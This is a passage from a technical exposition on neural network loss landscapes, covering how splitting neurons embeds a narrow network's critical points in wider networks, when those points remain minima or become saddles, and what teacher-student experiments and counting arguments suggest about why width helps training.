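This sum need not be zero, even though the narrow network is at a critical point. With the three training examples used earlier and a′ = 1, the slope is about −0.008.

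For a neuron with input weights w′ and an output weight of zero, the problem is the slope for the output weight:

(1/N) Σ e_k σ(w′·x_k).

This measures whether the new neuron's output is correlated with the remaining errors. If it is, giving the neuron a small output weight of the right sign lowers the loss. In the three-example problem, w′ = 2 gives a slope of about −0.012, so a small positive output weight would lower the loss. The slope would be zero for every w′ only if the errors were uncorrelated with the output of every possible neuron.

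Combining the two methods, so that the new neuron is inactive and its output weight is zero, does keep the gradient at zero. However, Fukumizu and colleagues note that this generally gives a single critical point with no flat direction, whereas splitting a neuron gives a line of them.

ReLU is an exception because a ReLU neuron can be inactive over a whole region of its input weights. If its weighted sum is negative for every training input, it outputs zero on all of them. Small changes to its weights then leave the training loss unchanged, whatever its output weights are, so all its slopes are zero and each of its input and output weights adds a flat direction. A new neuron with 10 input weights and 3 output weights adds 13. The neuron may still be active on inputs outside the training set, and the wide network then computes a different function on those inputs.

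### Splitting neurons in several layers at once

Adding neurons one at a time does not produce every embedded point of a deeper network. *Embedding Principle* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a longer journal follow-up to the 2021 paper, describes a broader class of embeddings that widen several layers together.

Suppose that a neuron in the first hidden layer feeds a neuron in the second through a weight w, and split each of them into two equal copies. There are now four connections between the copies. Splitting the neurons one after the other gives each connection the weight w/2. But the following weights also work, for any number s:

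| | From the first lower copy | From the second lower copy |
|---|---|---|
| To the first upper copy | sw | (1 − s)w |
| To the second upper copy | (1 − s)w | sw |

The two lower copies have the same output, so each upper copy still receives a total weight of sw + (1 − s)w = w, and the network's function is unchanged. In the backward direction, each upper copy carries half the original error signal, so each lower copy receives ½s + ½(1 − s) = ½ of the signal that the original lower neuron received, as after an ordinary equal split. The slopes are again multiples of the original ones, so a zero gradient stays zero. Separate splits do not provide the additional free parameter s.

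By counting these parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate in the 2022 paper that the embedded set has dimension

K + Σ K_l K_(l−1),

where K_l is the number of neurons added to layer l and K is the total. Nothing is added to the input or output layer, so a network with one hidden layer still has a K-dimensional set. With two hidden layers and ten new neurons in each, the estimate rises from 20 to 120. Zhang and colleagues present this as a heuristic argument, because the splitting coefficients multiply the connection weights in the conditions for an embedding. For the same reason, these larger sets are generally curved, although they contain the flat K-dimensional sets of the 2021 theorem.

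The 2022 paper also adds "null" neurons, which have zero input weights, zero output weights and any bias. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's weighted sum, so a null neuron has a constant output. The slope for its output weight is that constant times the average error signal in the layer above. If that layer has biases, their slopes equal the average error signal, so it is zero at a critical point. The null neuron's bias can therefore take any value, which provides the flat direction that was missing when the network had no biases.

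### Adding layers

The 2021 paper left open whether networks of different depths are related in a similar way. Bai, Luo and colleagues took up the question in *Embedding Principle in Depth for the Loss Landscape Analysis* (2024), after observing that networks of different depths stalled at almost the same loss on Iris and on MNIST. They proved that a shallow network's critical points reappear in deeper ones. The proof inserts a layer that acts as a linear map on the training inputs.

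A ReLU neuron can do this because it leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose that one neuron's output h lies between −5 and 5 on the training data, and that the next layer receives 3h. Insert a neuron that computes ReLU(h + 10), then multiply its output by 3 and subtract 30. Since h + 10 is always positive on the training data, the next layer receives

3(h + 10) − 30 = 3h,

as before. The number 10 could be anything above 5, and there is a similar freedom in how the factor of 3 is divided between the weights before and after the inserted neuron. One critical point thus becomes a set of them. The gradient stays at zero because each slope in the deeper network is a linear combination of slopes in the shallower one.

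The general construction requires the inserted layer to have at least as many neurons as the smaller of its two neighboring layers. The activation function must also be linear with nonzero slope on some interval. Tanh has no such interval, but it is nearly linear close to zero, so the result holds approximately for tanh, to any desired accuracy.

Embedding in depth is less general than embedding in width because it depends on the training inputs. Bai and colleagues prove that the two networks agree on the training inputs and in a neighbourhood of each, but they may differ elsewhere. In the example, an input that gives h = −12 would be passed on as −30 instead of −36. Every added training input also has to fall on the straight segment, so adding data can only reduce the number of ways to insert the layer.

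### Critical points that do not depend on the data

When a network is made wider, too, some points are critical only for particular data. *Uncovering Critical Sets of Deep Neural Networks via Sample-Independent Critical Lifting* (Zhang, Zhang and Luo, 2025) defines this distinction using all the data sets for which a given setting of the narrow network is a critical point. A setting of the wide network that computes the same function is "sample-independent" if it is critical for all of these data sets, and "sample-dependent" if it is critical for only some of them. Every point produced by splitting is sample-independent.

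The sample-dependent critical points come from neurons whose output weights are zero. For a two-layer network with one output, the 2025 paper proves that almost no choice of input weights for these neurons gives a critical point. The theorem covers smooth activation functions such as tanh and assumes that the narrow network does not fit the data perfectly, that no training input is zero, and that no two training inputs are equal or opposite.

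The proof treats the slope (1/N) Σ e_k σ(w′·x_k) as a function of w′. For these activation functions, the slope is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The first case would require the functions σ(w′·x_k) for different examples to cancel for every w′, which the assumptions on the inputs rule out.

The exceptional choices of w′ do exist, as a small example in the paper shows. The narrow network is a single tanh neuron with a = 1 and w = 1.0258, and the training inputs are ¼, 1, 4 and 16. The targets make the errors 1, −0.5835, 0.3 and −0.1, for which the neuron is at a critical point to within rounding. Now add a second neuron with an output weight of zero. Three values of its input weight give a critical point:

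- At w′ = 1.0258, the new neuron is a copy of the first, so this is an ordinary split with c = 1.
- At w′ = 0, its output is always zero. Both of its slopes vanish for any data.
- At w′ ≈ 0.1236, its output happens to be uncorrelated with the errors.

When the targets change in a way that keeps the narrow network at its critical point, the first two values stay fixed and the third changes, so only the third is sample-dependent. Zhang and colleagues prove that sample-dependent points exist whenever there are at least two more training examples than parameters in the narrow network. The network here has two parameters and four training examples, so it just meets this condition.

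The 2025 paper also shows that the known embeddings do not produce every sample-independent point. One example is a network with three hidden layers, an activation function with σ(0) = 0, and only zero weights in the first two hidden layers. The network outputs zero whatever its remaining weights are, and all of its slopes are zero for any data. A neuron added to the third hidden layer can also have any weights, but the known embeddings reach only some of these settings because they tie the new neuron's weights to existing ones. For networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that embeddings produce all sample-independent points.

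### Limits of the principle

The Embedding Principle does not imply that all of a wide network's critical points come from narrower ones. Zhang and colleagues looked for embedded and non-embedded critical points by training tanh networks with one, two and three hidden neurons, 200 times each, on a one-dimensional fitting problem. They kept every parameter setting reached during training where the gradient was below 10⁻¹⁰. Excluding those that output zero everywhere, they found four distinct cases. One came from the one-neuron network and two from the two-neuron network. The fourth appeared only with three neurons, so it was not embedded. The search could only find critical points that training came close to, so it does not show how common each kind is overall.

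The principle is also of little use when the narrow network has no critical points to embed. This can happen with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which penalises a network for assigning a low probability to the correct class. If a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its output weights raises the probabilities it assigns to the correct classes and lowers the loss further. For a single example with score z for the correct answer, the loss ln(1 + e^(−z)) keeps falling as z grows and never reaches a minimum. Zhang and colleagues expect narrow networks to supply approximate critical points in such cases, but leave open how to define these points.

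Finally, the proof assumes that the loss depends on the parameters only through the network's output. Weight decay breaks this assumption because it penalises the weights themselves. At a critical point of the penalised loss, the slope from the data and the slope from the penalty cancel. After a neuron is split, each copy's output weight has the same slope from the data as the original's, but the slope from the penalty has changed in proportion to the weight, so they no longer cancel. For ReLU neurons, a modified split avoids this problem. Multiplying both the input and output weights by √c in one copy and by √(1 − c) in the other, with c between 0 and 1, preserves the function and the total penalty and keeps the gradient at zero. Tanh neurons can't be rescaled this way, so the line of critical points that splitting creates generally disappears under weight decay.

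## When an embedded minimum stays a minimum and when it becomes a saddle

Splitting a neuron at a minimum of a narrow network always gives a critical point of the wide network, but not always a minimum, because the copies can then move apart and this may lower the loss. In a two-layer network with one output, the inner Hessian of the split neuron and the splitting coefficients determine in nearly every case whether this point is a minimum or a saddle.

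### Moving two copies apart

We can split a neuron with a single input weight w and an output weight a into two copies with output weights ca and (1 − c)a. We then raise the first copy's input weight by (1 − c)t and lower the second's by ct, where t is small.

1. To first order, shifting an input weight by δ changes a neuron's contribution to the output by its output weight times σ′(wx)xδ. For the first copy this is c(1 − c)at·σ′(wx)x, and for the second it is the same amount with the opposite sign. The two changes cancel.
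2. To second order, the shift adds the output weight times ½σ″(wx)x²δ². For the two copies together this comes to ½aσ″(wx)x²·c(1 − c)t², because c(1 − c)² + (1 − c)c² = c(1 − c).
3. The loss changes by the average, over the examples, of the error e_k times the change in output. Squared error also adds half the average squared change in output, but that is of order t⁴ and negligible.

The result is

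change in loss ≈ ½ · h · c(1 − c) · t², where h = (1/N) Σ e_k a σ″(w x_k) x_k².

For a neuron with one input weight, the inner Hessian is a single number, h. Suppose h = 2. With c = 0.5, the loss changes by +0.25t², so it rises when the copies separate. With c = 1.5, it changes by −0.75t², so the point is a saddle. Both points lie on the same line of critical points.

At a minimum of the narrow network, the curvature along w cannot be negative. That curvature is the sum of the Gauss–Newton part and h, so h can be negative if the Gauss–Newton part outweighs it. When the copies move apart, the output stays the same to first order, so only h contributes to the curvature.

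The tanh neuron from the previous section, with w = 0.5, a = 2 and training inputs 1, 2 and 3, is an example. Its Hessian has eigenvalues of about 2.56 and 0.047, so the narrow network is at a minimum. The curvature along w is about 2.07, the sum of 2.16 from the Gauss–Newton part and −0.089 from h. After an equal split, the loss changes by −0.011t², so the embedded point is a saddle. After the split with c = −3, the loss changes by +0.53t², and by the theorem below, this point is a minimum.

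For a neuron with several input weights, the inner Hessian is a matrix H_in, with x_k x_kᵀ in place of x_k². When the copies move apart along a direction u, uᵀH_in u replaces h. The matrix is positive definite if uᵀH_in u is positive for every direction u, negative definite if it is always negative, and indefinite if it takes both signs.

With more than two copies, let c_j be the share of the output weight that goes to copy j, and δ_j the shift in that copy's input weights. The first-order effects cancel if Σ c_j δ_j = 0, and the loss then changes by ½ Σ c_j δ_jᵀ H_in δ_j.

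Three copies with shares 1, 1 and −1 give a saddle for any nonzero h. Shifting the first two copies by t and −t changes the loss by ht². Shifting them both by t and the third by 2t changes it by −ht², so one of the two shifts lowers the loss and the other raises it.

### The classification for smooth activation functions

Ding and colleagues classify the points that come from splitting one neuron into any number of copies. Their theorems cover two-layer networks with one output, squared error and an activation function with a continuous second derivative. The table gives their results for a narrow network at a local minimum with nonzero loss.

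| Inner Hessian of the split neuron | Shares that give a minimum | Shares that give a saddle |
|---|---|---|
| Positive definite | All positive | Any set with a zero or negative share |
| Negative definite | One positive, all others negative | All other sets |
| Indefinite | None | All |
| Non-zero, with eigenvalues that are positive or zero | Undecided if all are positive | Any set with a zero or negative share |
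| Non-zero, with eigenvalues that are negative or zero | Undecided if one is positive and all others negative | All other sets |
| Zero, but the neuron is "locally effective" | Undecided | At least the sets with a zero share |
| Zero, and the neuron is "locally constant" | All | None |

With two copies, the minima are the points with c between 0 and 1 if the inner Hessian is positive definite, and the points with c below 0 or above 1 if it is negative definite. If it is indefinite, there are no minima, because the copies can always move apart in a direction that lowers the loss.

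Ding and colleagues also describe a "surely-saddle region", the set of shares that give a saddle for every non-zero inner Hessian. This region has positive volume, as they stress, but only with three or more copies. With two copies it contains just c = 0 and c = 1. With three it includes every set of two positive shares and one negative share, such as 1, 1 and −1.

The Hessian has zero eigenvalues along the line of critical points, so checking it isn't enough to prove that a point is a minimum. When the inner Hessian is positive definite, Ding and colleagues instead compare each nearby setting of the wide network with a narrow network in which the copies have merged into one neuron. This neuron's output weight is the sum of the copies' output weights, and its input weights are the weighted average of theirs. The merged network's loss cannot be lower than at the original point, which is a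 local minimum of the narrow network. The wide network's loss is at least as high as the merged network's, and the difference grows as the copies move away from their average.

Earlier theorems reached the same conclusions as the 2026 proof for definite and indefinite inner Hessians. Fukumizu and Amari's 2000 paper covered one added neuron, and the later paper by Fukumizu and colleagues covered any number. To show that a point is a minimum, these theorems require every Hessian eigenvalue of the narrow network to be positive. An embedded minimum never meets this condition because it is degenerate, so the theorems cannot be applied again to a network that splitting has already widened. The 2026 proof requires only a local minimum, so it can be applied repeatedly.

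When splitting is repeated, each copy's inner Hessian is the original's multiplied by that copy's share. For example, splitting a neuron with a negative definite inner Hessian into shares 2 and −1 gives a minimum. The copy with share −1 has a positive definite inner Hessian, so splitting it equally gives another minimum, with shares 2, −½ and −½. The copy with share 2 still has a negative definite inner Hessian, so splitting that copy equally instead gives a saddle, with shares 1, 1 and −1.

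### Splits that leave one copy idle

At c = 0 and c = 1, one copy has all the output weight and the other has none. The factor c(1 − c) is then zero, so moving the copies apart has no second-order effect. These points are still saddles if the inner Hessian is non-zero.

The proof starts by shifting a small amount of output weight to move along the line of critical points, from c = 0 to c = −ε if the inner Hessian has a positive eigenvalue, or to c = +ε if it has a negative one. In both cases the new point is a saddle with the same loss. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, there are points with lower loss arbitrarily close to c = 0.

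A combined move like this changes the loss only at third order. With h = 2, a shift of t from c = −ε changes the loss by about −εt². If ε and t are both 0.01, the loss falls by about one millionth, whereas the same shift at c = 1.5 lowers it by 75 millionths. When the narrow network is at a minimum, the Hessian at c = 0 and c = 1 has no negative eigenvalue, so these two points are non-strict saddles, which gradient flow leaves slowly. Widening the network by copying a neuron and setting the copy's output weight to zero starts training at one of these points.

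### When the inner Hessian is zero

When the inner Hessian is zero, higher derivatives determine whether the embedded minimum stays a minimum or becomes a saddle. Ding and colleagues define two kinds of neuron for this case. A neuron is locally effective if arbitrarily small changes to its input weights can make its output correlate with the remaining errors. It is locally constant if small changes to its input weights leave its output the same on every training example.

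Splitting a locally effective neuron always produces some saddles, such as the point where one copy gets none of the original output weight. Shifting that copy's input weights slightly can make its output correlate with the errors, and giving it a small output weight of the right sign then lowers the loss.

Splitting a locally constant neuron produces only minima, because small changes to the copies' input weights have no effect and only the sum of their output weights matters. A tanh neuron is never locally constant unless every training input is zero. A neuron that uses the cube of ReLU, which is smooth enough for the theorems, is locally constant if its weighted sum is negative on every training example.

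The theorems leave a small gap because a neuron can be neither locally effective nor locally constant. Suppose a training set has two examples, both with input 1, and targets 0 and 2. The best possible output is 1, which leaves errors of 1 and −1. Any neuron gives the same output on both examples, so its output never correlates with the errors and the neuron is not locally effective. The output of a tanh neuron still varies with its input weight, so the neuron is not locally constant either. The answer is clear here without the theorems, because no network can do better than an output of 1, so every embedded point is a global minimum even though the loss is not zero.

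Tanh networks fall into the gap almost only when inputs are duplicated in this way. Under the assumptions of Zhang, Zhang and Luo's 2025 theorem, which rule out such duplicates, a tanh neuron's output correlates with the errors for almost every choice of input weights. Every neuron is therefore locally effective, so splitting any neuron with a non-zero output weight gives at least some saddles.

### Saddles stay saddles

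If the narrow network is at a saddle, every split gives a saddle. The narrow network has settings close to the saddle with a lower loss. The wide network can compute the same function as each of these, and so reach the same loss, by moving all the copies' input weights together and changing their output weights in proportion to their shares.

Ding and colleagues prove this for two-layer networks. Their argument uses only the fact that splitting preserves the function at every parameter setting, so it also applies to deeper networks. It also covers non-strict saddles, which the Hessian's eigenvalues alone cannot distinguish from minima.

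### Networks with several outputs

If the network has several outputs, an embedded point can be a saddle even when the inner Hessian is definite and all the shares have the right signs. Fukumizu and colleagues trace this to a cross term in the Hessian between the copies' input and output weights.

The cross term comes from sums that must be zero in a network with one output but not in a network with several. For output m, let

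g_m = (1/N) Σ e_(k,m) σ′(w x_k) x_k,

where e_(k,m) is the error of output m on example k. If there is one output, the slope for the neuron's input weight is a·g, so at a critical point g = 0 unless the output weight is zero. If there are several, with output weights v_1, v_2 and so on, the slope is Σ v_m g_m, and only this total has to be zero. For example, a neuron with output weights 2 and 4 is at a critical point if g_1 = 0.2 and g_2 = −0.1, since 2 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.

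Now split this neuron and move the copies apart as before, but also transfer an amount s of the first output's weight from the second copy to the first. The first-order effects still cancel, and the loss changes by

½ · h · c(1 − c) · t² + g_1 · s · t.

The expression has no s² term to offset the cross term. With h = 2 and c = 0.5, setting s = −2t gives 0.25t² − 0.4t² = −0.15t², so this point is a strict saddle, whereas a one-output network would have a minimum here. The same choice of s lowers the loss for every value of c, including 0 and 1.

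The loss can decrease only if the two copies have output weights in different proportions, so that one copy contributes more to the first output and the other contributes more to the second. If both output weights change in the original ratio of 2 to 4, the contributions of g_1 and g_2 cancel and there is no cross term.

Fukumizu and colleagues proved that an embedded minimum becomes a saddle, for any non-zero shares, if the inner Hessian is indefinite, or if it is definite and the cross term is not zero. The cross term is zero only if every g_m is individually zero. In a network with ten outputs and 784 input weights per neuron, a zero gradient imposes only 784 conditions on the 7,840 sums that make up the g_m, so with squared error they would all be zero only by coincidence or because the fit is perfect.

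Two-class softmax classifiers are an exception. Their two errors are always equal and opposite, so they behave like networks with one output.

The minima that the 2026 classification identifies are therefore mainly a feature of two-layer networks with one output. Most classifiers and all language models have many outputs. Even in a deep network with one output, a neuron in an early layer usually feeds several neurons in the next layer, and the calculation above applies there too, with backpropagated error signals in place of the output errors.

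### ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, whether an embedded minimum stays a minimum depends on how the new neuron is added. Fukumizu and colleagues prove that it always does if the neuron is inactive on every training input, because the loss near the new point then depends only on the original weights, which are already at a minimum.

Splitting a ReLU neuron gives a saddle under two mild conditions: no training input lies exactly at the neuron's kink, and the cross term is not zero. Away from the kink ReLU is linear, so σ″ = 0 and the inner Hessian is zero. Moving the copies apart therefore has no effect on its own, and only the cross term g_1·s·t remains. Reversing the sign of s reverses the sign of this term, so the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues in these directions come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign, which makes the point a saddle.

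A wide ReLU network with several outputs thus has both minima and saddles that correspond to the same minimum of a narrow network. These points give the same outputs on the training data and differ only in whether the extra neuron is inactive or a copy of an existing one.

With one output, the cross term is zero, so the theorem about saddles does not apply. Splitting a ReLU neuron then keeps a minimum a minimum for every c, if the neuron's output weight is nonzero and no training input lies at the kink. Near the split point, both copies are active on the same training inputs and are linear there. Two copies with weights a₁, w₁ and a₂, w₂ contribute (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)·x, and a single neuron with suitable weights can contribute the same. Near the split point, the wide network therefore cannot reach a lower loss than the narrow network has at its minimum.

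ReLU differs from tanh here because of how the activation functions bend. Two copies of a tanh neuron can together produce a curve that one neuron cannot, while two copies of a ReLU neuron that are active on the same inputs can produce only another straight line. Ding and colleagues limit their theorems to smooth activation functions and refer to a separate classification of ReLU-like networks, which Wu, Şimşek and Ged published in 2024.

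### Perfect fits

If the narrow network fits the training data perfectly, every embedded point is a global minimum, because the loss cannot fall below zero. This holds for any shares, any number of outputs and any way of adding neurons that leaves the training outputs unchanged.

When every error is zero, the inner Hessian and the cross term are both zero. Separating two copies of a tanh neuron by t then changes the outputs by an amount of order t², so the squared-error loss rises only by order t⁴.

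Splitting therefore adds more zero eigenvalues at a perfect fit than elsewhere. If some error remains, only one is guaranteed for each added neuron. At a perfect fit, each added neuron contributes one for each of its weights, though along some of the corresponding directions the loss still rises at fourth order.

### Counting negative eigenvalues

For one output, the wide network's Hessian separates into two blocks. Fukumizu and colleagues show that one block is the narrow network's own Hessian, and that the other combines the inner Hessian with the shares. Their proof leads to a simple count. Suppose that p of the shares are positive, q are negative and none is zero, and that the inner Hessian has n₊ positive and n₋ negative eigenvalues. The split then adds

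(p − 1)·n₋ + q·n₊

negative eigenvalues. If the inner Hessian is positive definite and all the shares are positive, this is zero, in agreement with the table. An equal split into two copies adds n₋ negative eigenvalues, and an equal split into three adds 2n₋.

In the 2021 experiment where each equal split added a zero eigenvalue, Zhang and colleagues also counted the negative eigenvalues for a curve-fitting task and the Iris dataset.

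| Width | Negative eigenvalues, curve fitting | Negative eigenvalues, Iris |
|---|---|---|
| 2, before splitting | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 |

On the curve-fitting task, all the eigenvalues were positive at width 2, so the narrow network was at a minimum. The first split turned that minimum into a saddle. On Iris, the narrow network was already at a saddle, and each split added two more negative eigenvalues.

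The curve-fitting counts match the formula with n₋ = 1. They also suggest that no other choice of shares would have kept the minimum. If the hidden neurons had biases, as in the paper's general definition of a network, each new neuron added three parameters: an input weight, a bias and an output weight. One of the three new eigenvalues was zero and one was negative, so the third was positive. The inner Hessian, which here covers the input weight and the bias, would then be indefinite, with one eigenvalue of each sign, so every split would give a saddle.

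On Iris, the cross term could account for the whole increase. In a network trained with squared error and one output for each of the three flower species, there are two independent ways to change the ratios between a copy's output weights, and each can produce one negative eigenvalue.

When a neuron in a one-output network is split into k equal copies, each eigenvalue of the inner Hessian reappears k − 1 times, divided by k. For the tanh neuron with h = −0.089, two copies give one negative eigenvalue of about −0.044, and three copies give two of about −0.030. A hundred copies would give 99 negative eigenvalues, each a hundredth of h. Zhang and colleagues infer from the growing number of negative eigenvalues that a wider network escapes the critical point more easily, but the number alone does not establish this, because the eigenvalues also shrink.

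The experiment is also small. It covers two tasks, with one trained critical point for each, and tests only equal splits, the splits that preserve a minimum when the inner Hessian is positive definite. It shows that a minimum can become a saddle but not how often this happens. How often training ends at a minimum preserved by splitting is a separate empirical question.

### Further widening cannot undo a strict saddle

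Zhang and colleagues proved in 2022 that once an embedding turns a minimum into a strict saddle, further embedding cannot turn it back into a minimum. This is because embedding a critical point into a wider network can increase the numbers of negative, zero and positive Hessian eigenvalues but cannot decrease any of them. The theorem covers networks of any depth and every embedding that meets the paper's definition. Such an embedding is a one-to-one affine map of the parameters that preserves the network's function and the span of each layer's neuron outputs, and maps critical points to critical points.

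For the negative eigenvalues, the reason is short. Write the embedding as θ_wide = Aθ + b, where A is a matrix and b a constant vector. The wide network's loss at Aθ + b equals the narrow network's loss at θ, for every θ. Differentiating this equality twice gives

Aᵀ H_wide A = H_narrow.

If the narrow network's loss curves downwards along a direction v, the wide network's loss curves downwards along Av. Because the embedding is one-to-one, independent directions stay independent, so the wide network's Hessian has at least as many negative eigenvalues as the narrow network's. The same reasoning applies to positive eigenvalues.

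A minimum can therefore remain a minimum through several rounds of widening, if the shares are right each time. Once a split produces a negative eigenvalue, every later embedding of that point is a strict saddle. Only narrowing the network can reverse this, because merging the copies removes the directions in which they could move apart.

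## The view that extra width makes training easier by turning minima into saddles

Splitting a neuron can turn a bad minimum into a saddle but never a saddle into a minimum, and a network that fits the data perfectly still does so after the split. Adding neurons therefore seems to remove bad minima and keep every good solution, so Ding and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that width helps training.

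Extra neurons also connect global minima to one another. Şimşek and colleagues consider the smallest network that can fit the data perfectly, with r\* neurons, and assume that its solution is unique apart from the order of the neurons. That network has r\*! separate global minima, and adding one neuron joins them into a single connected set. The spare neuron has an output weight of zero, so its input weights can change freely until they match those of another neuron. Output weight can then move gradually from that neuron to the spare one, until that neuron's output weight is zero and it becomes the spare. Repeating these steps produces every order of the neurons, and the loss stays at zero throughout.

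### How often training gets stuck

If a narrow network can fit its target perfectly, any failure to do so is a failure of training. Safran and Shamir (2017) studied such a problem in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. They trained "student" networks of n ReLU neurons to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network of k ReLU neurons, whose input weight vectors had length one and were at right angles to each other. Every output weight was 1, and the loss was the average squared error over normally distributed inputs, not over a finite training set.

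They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes up to 20. They counted the runs that ended at a minimum with non-zero loss and used exact arithmetic to prove that each minimum existed.

| Teacher neurons | Stuck at the same width | Stuck with one extra neuron | Stuck with two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
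| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |

One extra neuron helps less as the problem grows. Two extra neurons prevented every failure, but the experiment stopped at 20 student neurons, so two may not be enough for larger teachers.

### Splitting in the teacher–student problem

In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) used neuron splitting to explain part of this effect. They considered students with no more neurons than the teacher, and minima where the lengths of the neurons' input weight vectors add up to at most k. They proved that every such minimum with non-zero loss has at least one neuron that gives a saddle when split into any two positive shares.

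They could not prove that all minima meet the condition on lengths, so they tested it. For each width from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent 500 times from ordinary random starts and 100 times from starts with very large weights. Every minimum they found met the condition, and at each one, splitting any one of the neurons would have given a saddle.

This is consistent with the earlier result that splitting a ReLU neuron in a one-output network preserves a minimum, because that result relies on a finite training set. With finitely many inputs, the two copies can tilt slightly apart without any input crossing the kink. Normally distributed inputs lie everywhere, so any tilt moves some of them across it. Averaged over all inputs, the kink acts like a smooth bend, and the neuron has a non-zero inner Hessian. On a large finite training set, the split point is still a minimum, but probably only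 within a tiny region, beyond which the loss behaves like the average over all inputs and falls.

Widening also has a drawback near the global minima. When student and teacher have the same width, the loss curves upwards in every direction around each global minimum, with curvature of at least 0.09. Safran and colleagues proved that adding even one neuron to the student creates points with negative curvature arbitrarily close to the global minima, and that several standard conditions for fast convergence then fail. They also showed that these points are rare, and that most directions away from a global minimum lead to points where gradient descent still moves back towards it.

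### Other bad minima of the wide network

Even if splitting a neuron at a bad minimum always gives a saddle, the wider network may have other bad minima. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, object that adding a neuron by splitting is contrived. They instead follow families of minima as the student gains neurons in the same teacher–student problem.

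One family contains minima for every teacher of 6 or more neurons when the student has the same width. With one extra neuron, it still contains minima for teachers of 8 or more. With two extra neurons, it contains no minima. These thresholds match Safran and Shamir's experiments, where the smallest problems in which runs got stuck had 6 teacher and 6 student neurons, or 8 teacher and 9 student neurons.

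In a more symmetric family, adding one neuron turns every minimum into a saddle, but the loss curves downward only slightly there. The new negative eigenvalue approaches about −0.0075 as the teacher grows. At that curvature, gradient flow takes about 92 units of time to double its distance from the saddle.

Safran and colleagues acknowledge that widening can create new minima that their theorem does not cover, but say these seem to be less common and a much smaller obstacle. This claim fits the results in the table above for two extra neurons better than those for one.

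### Counting critical sets and global minima

Şimşek and colleagues compare the number of embedded critical sets with the number of sets of global minima. Suppose a network with r neurons is at a critical point and splitting widens it to m neurons. Each of the m neurons copies one of the r originals, and every original has at least one copy. Each such assignment gives a separate flat set of critical points, so the number of sets is

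G(r, m) = Σ (−1)^(r−i) · C(r, i) · i^m, summed over i = 1, …, r,

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from r. For r = 2 and m = 3, there are 2³ = 8 ways to assign three neurons to two originals. Two of these leave out an original, so G = 6.

A perfect fit can fill a wide network in more ways. A spare neuron with an output weight of zero can then have any input weights. Several spare neurons can also share the same input weights if their output weights add up to zero. The number of flat sets of global minima is therefore larger:

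T(r\*, m) = G(r\*, m) + Σ C(m, u) · G(r\*, m − u) · g(u), summed over u = 1, …, m − r\*.

Here u is the number of spare neurons and g(u) is the number of ways to sort them into groups, which is 1, 2, 5 and 15 for u = 1, 2, 3 and 4. For r\* = 2 and m = 3, T = 6 + 3 · 2 · 1 = 12.

The table applies both formulas to a single critical point of a network with one neuron too few for a perfect fit.

| Smallest width that fits perfectly, r\* | Width, m | Critical sets, G(r\* − 1, m) | Sets of global minima, T(r\*, m) | Critical sets per set of global minima |
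|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1,022 | 7,675,440 | 0.00013 |
| 4 | 5 | 150 | 360 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 31 | 8.7 × 10³⁵ | 1.3 × 10³⁵ | 6.6 |
| 30 | 37 | 9.0 × 10⁴⁷ | 9.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 0.93 |

In the first row, splitting alone produces 55,980 of the sets of global minima, and spare neurons account for the rest.

The effect of widening depends on how many surplus neurons there are to place. At width 31, a copy of the 30-neuron solution has one surplus neuron, while a copy of the 29-neuron critical point has two. Two surplus neurons can be placed in many more ways than one, so the critical point produces more sets than the solution does. In a very wide network of m neurons, nearly every neuron can copy any original. That gives about 30^m assignments for the solution and 29^m for the critical point, so each further neuron increases the solution's share. With these sizes, the sets of global minima first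 outnumber the critical sets at width 37.

Depth strengthens both effects. If every hidden layer has the same width, the number of sets is the product of the numbers for each layer, so the ratio for one layer is raised to the power of the number of hidden layers. When three hidden layers each grow from 30 to 31 neurons, the critical sets from a network with 29 neurons in every layer outnumber the sets of global minima by about 290 to 1. When the three layers each grow from 3 to 10 neurons, the sets of global minima outnumber the critical sets by more than 400 billion to 1.

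These counts are for one critical point. A narrow network with many distinct critical points would produce proportionally more critical sets, and the sets of global minima would outnumber them only at a greater width. Critical points of even narrower networks add more sets. The formulas also do not cover ReLU networks, where rescaling symmetry changes the count.

### What the counts leave out

Şimşek and colleagues tested the effect of width with a teacher network of four neurons with sigmoid activation, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They trained student networks on a grid of 1,681 points in the plane, from 50 random starts at each width. Only a fraction of the students with 5 neurons reached a global minimum, while students with 45 neurons did so consistently. With three hidden layers, slightly widened students typically failed and greatly widened ones consistently succeeded.

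In another experiment, 50 students with 10 neurons each used an activation function that adds a sigmoid to a smooth version of ReLU, and all of them succeeded. Each of their 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of a teacher neuron or a spare whose contribution cancelled out. For example, 34 had an output weight of zero, and 54 belonged to pairs whose output weights added up to zero. This agrees with the description of the global minima behind T. The success rate isn't directly comparable with those at widths 5 and 45, because the activation function was also different.

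The counts do not explain why many runs fail at width 5. If the networks with three, two and one neurons each have one critical point, they produce 150 + 30 + 1 = 181 critical sets at that width, already fewer than the 360 sets of global minima. At least some of the failed students also ended at a local minimum, and the number of saddles is a poor guide to how often that happens.

A more basic objection is that the number of sets does not measure how much of parameter space leads to them. A thousand sets that few training paths reach could matter less than one that many reach. Şimşek and colleagues note that all these sets, good and bad, are tiny compared with the whole parameter space, and say this is why they compare the numbers of sets rather than their sizes. Their experiments support the general trend, since training succeeded more often in wider networks. But they measured success rates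 at only a few widths, and the same trend also follows from other explanations.

### As many neurons as training examples

Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, rule out one kind of trap without using embedding. They define a bad basin as a bounded set of parameter settings that has a lower loss than everything immediately around it but contains no global minimum. They proved that a fully connected network has no bad basins if its last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, N. The theorem covers any depth, any continuous activation function and any convex loss, and requires only that the examples all differ in at least one input coordinate.

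The main idea fits in three steps:

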